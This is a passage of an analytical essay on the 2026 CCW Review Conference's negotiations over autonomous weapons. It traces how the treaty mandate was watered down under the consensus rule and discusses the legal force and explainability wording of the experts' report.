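The GGE recommended that the CCW's Review Conference endorse its set of elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Support for a treaty was growing. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported 98 by the middle of the November conference. Some of these states may be less committed, because Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the 98 as "supporting or open to"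 negotiating a treaty.

Under the consensus rule, a majority isn't enough. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the proposed mandate shrank. Løvold plainly wanted a treaty, but Jurist's account of the outcome agrees with Løvold's on the main points.

| When | Proposed task for the next two years |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
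| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone could explain |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. It had told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that each state should decide how to keep control of its weapons. According to Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms.

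The group will therefore work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots objected that the result would delay prohibitions on weapons that target people.

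The new mandate goes further than the earlier one because it requires the group to produce an instrument, not just elements of one. The four disputed terms could return, but any state that objected to them in September can block them again. Supporters of explainability may do better with concrete duties, such as keeping logs and testing in representative conditions, which don't require agreement on what the word means. Løvold expects states that want strong rules to pursue them outside the CCW, where they could agree on a treaty without Russia or the United States. Such a treaty could define explainability much more precisely, but it wouldn't bind states that stayed out.

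### What the text binds anyone to do

The September report creates no legal duties. Portugal and France reminded other delegations on 3 September that the talks were not treaty negotiations, and adopting an expert report does not make it binding law. Some paragraphs use "must", but Türkiye stated for the record that it reads these as reflecting existing obligations, which apply to each state only as far as that state has already accepted them. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, added that its agreement did not mean it accepted the paragraphs as settled customary law.

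Türkiye also said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty, and that nothing in the report requires anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. An army could still put most of what its operators need to know on the munition's manual page without them. But it might need some of the training data to find out why the munition confuses excavators with tanks, and on Türkiye's reading it would have to get that access through its contract with the manufacturer.

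The record gives only limited support to opponents of a duty to explain, who may now argue that states considered the idea and rejected it. The United Kingdom and Australia questioned the wording, but both wanted decision-makers to have systems that are explainable to some degree. States were looking for wording that all of them could accept, so a term's absence from the report shows only that at least one state objected. Under Türkiye's own reservation, the text doesn't alter existing obligations, so it can't reduce them either. A commander who launches the munition over a town without knowing what could trigger it therefore can't cite the deletion of the words as a defence.
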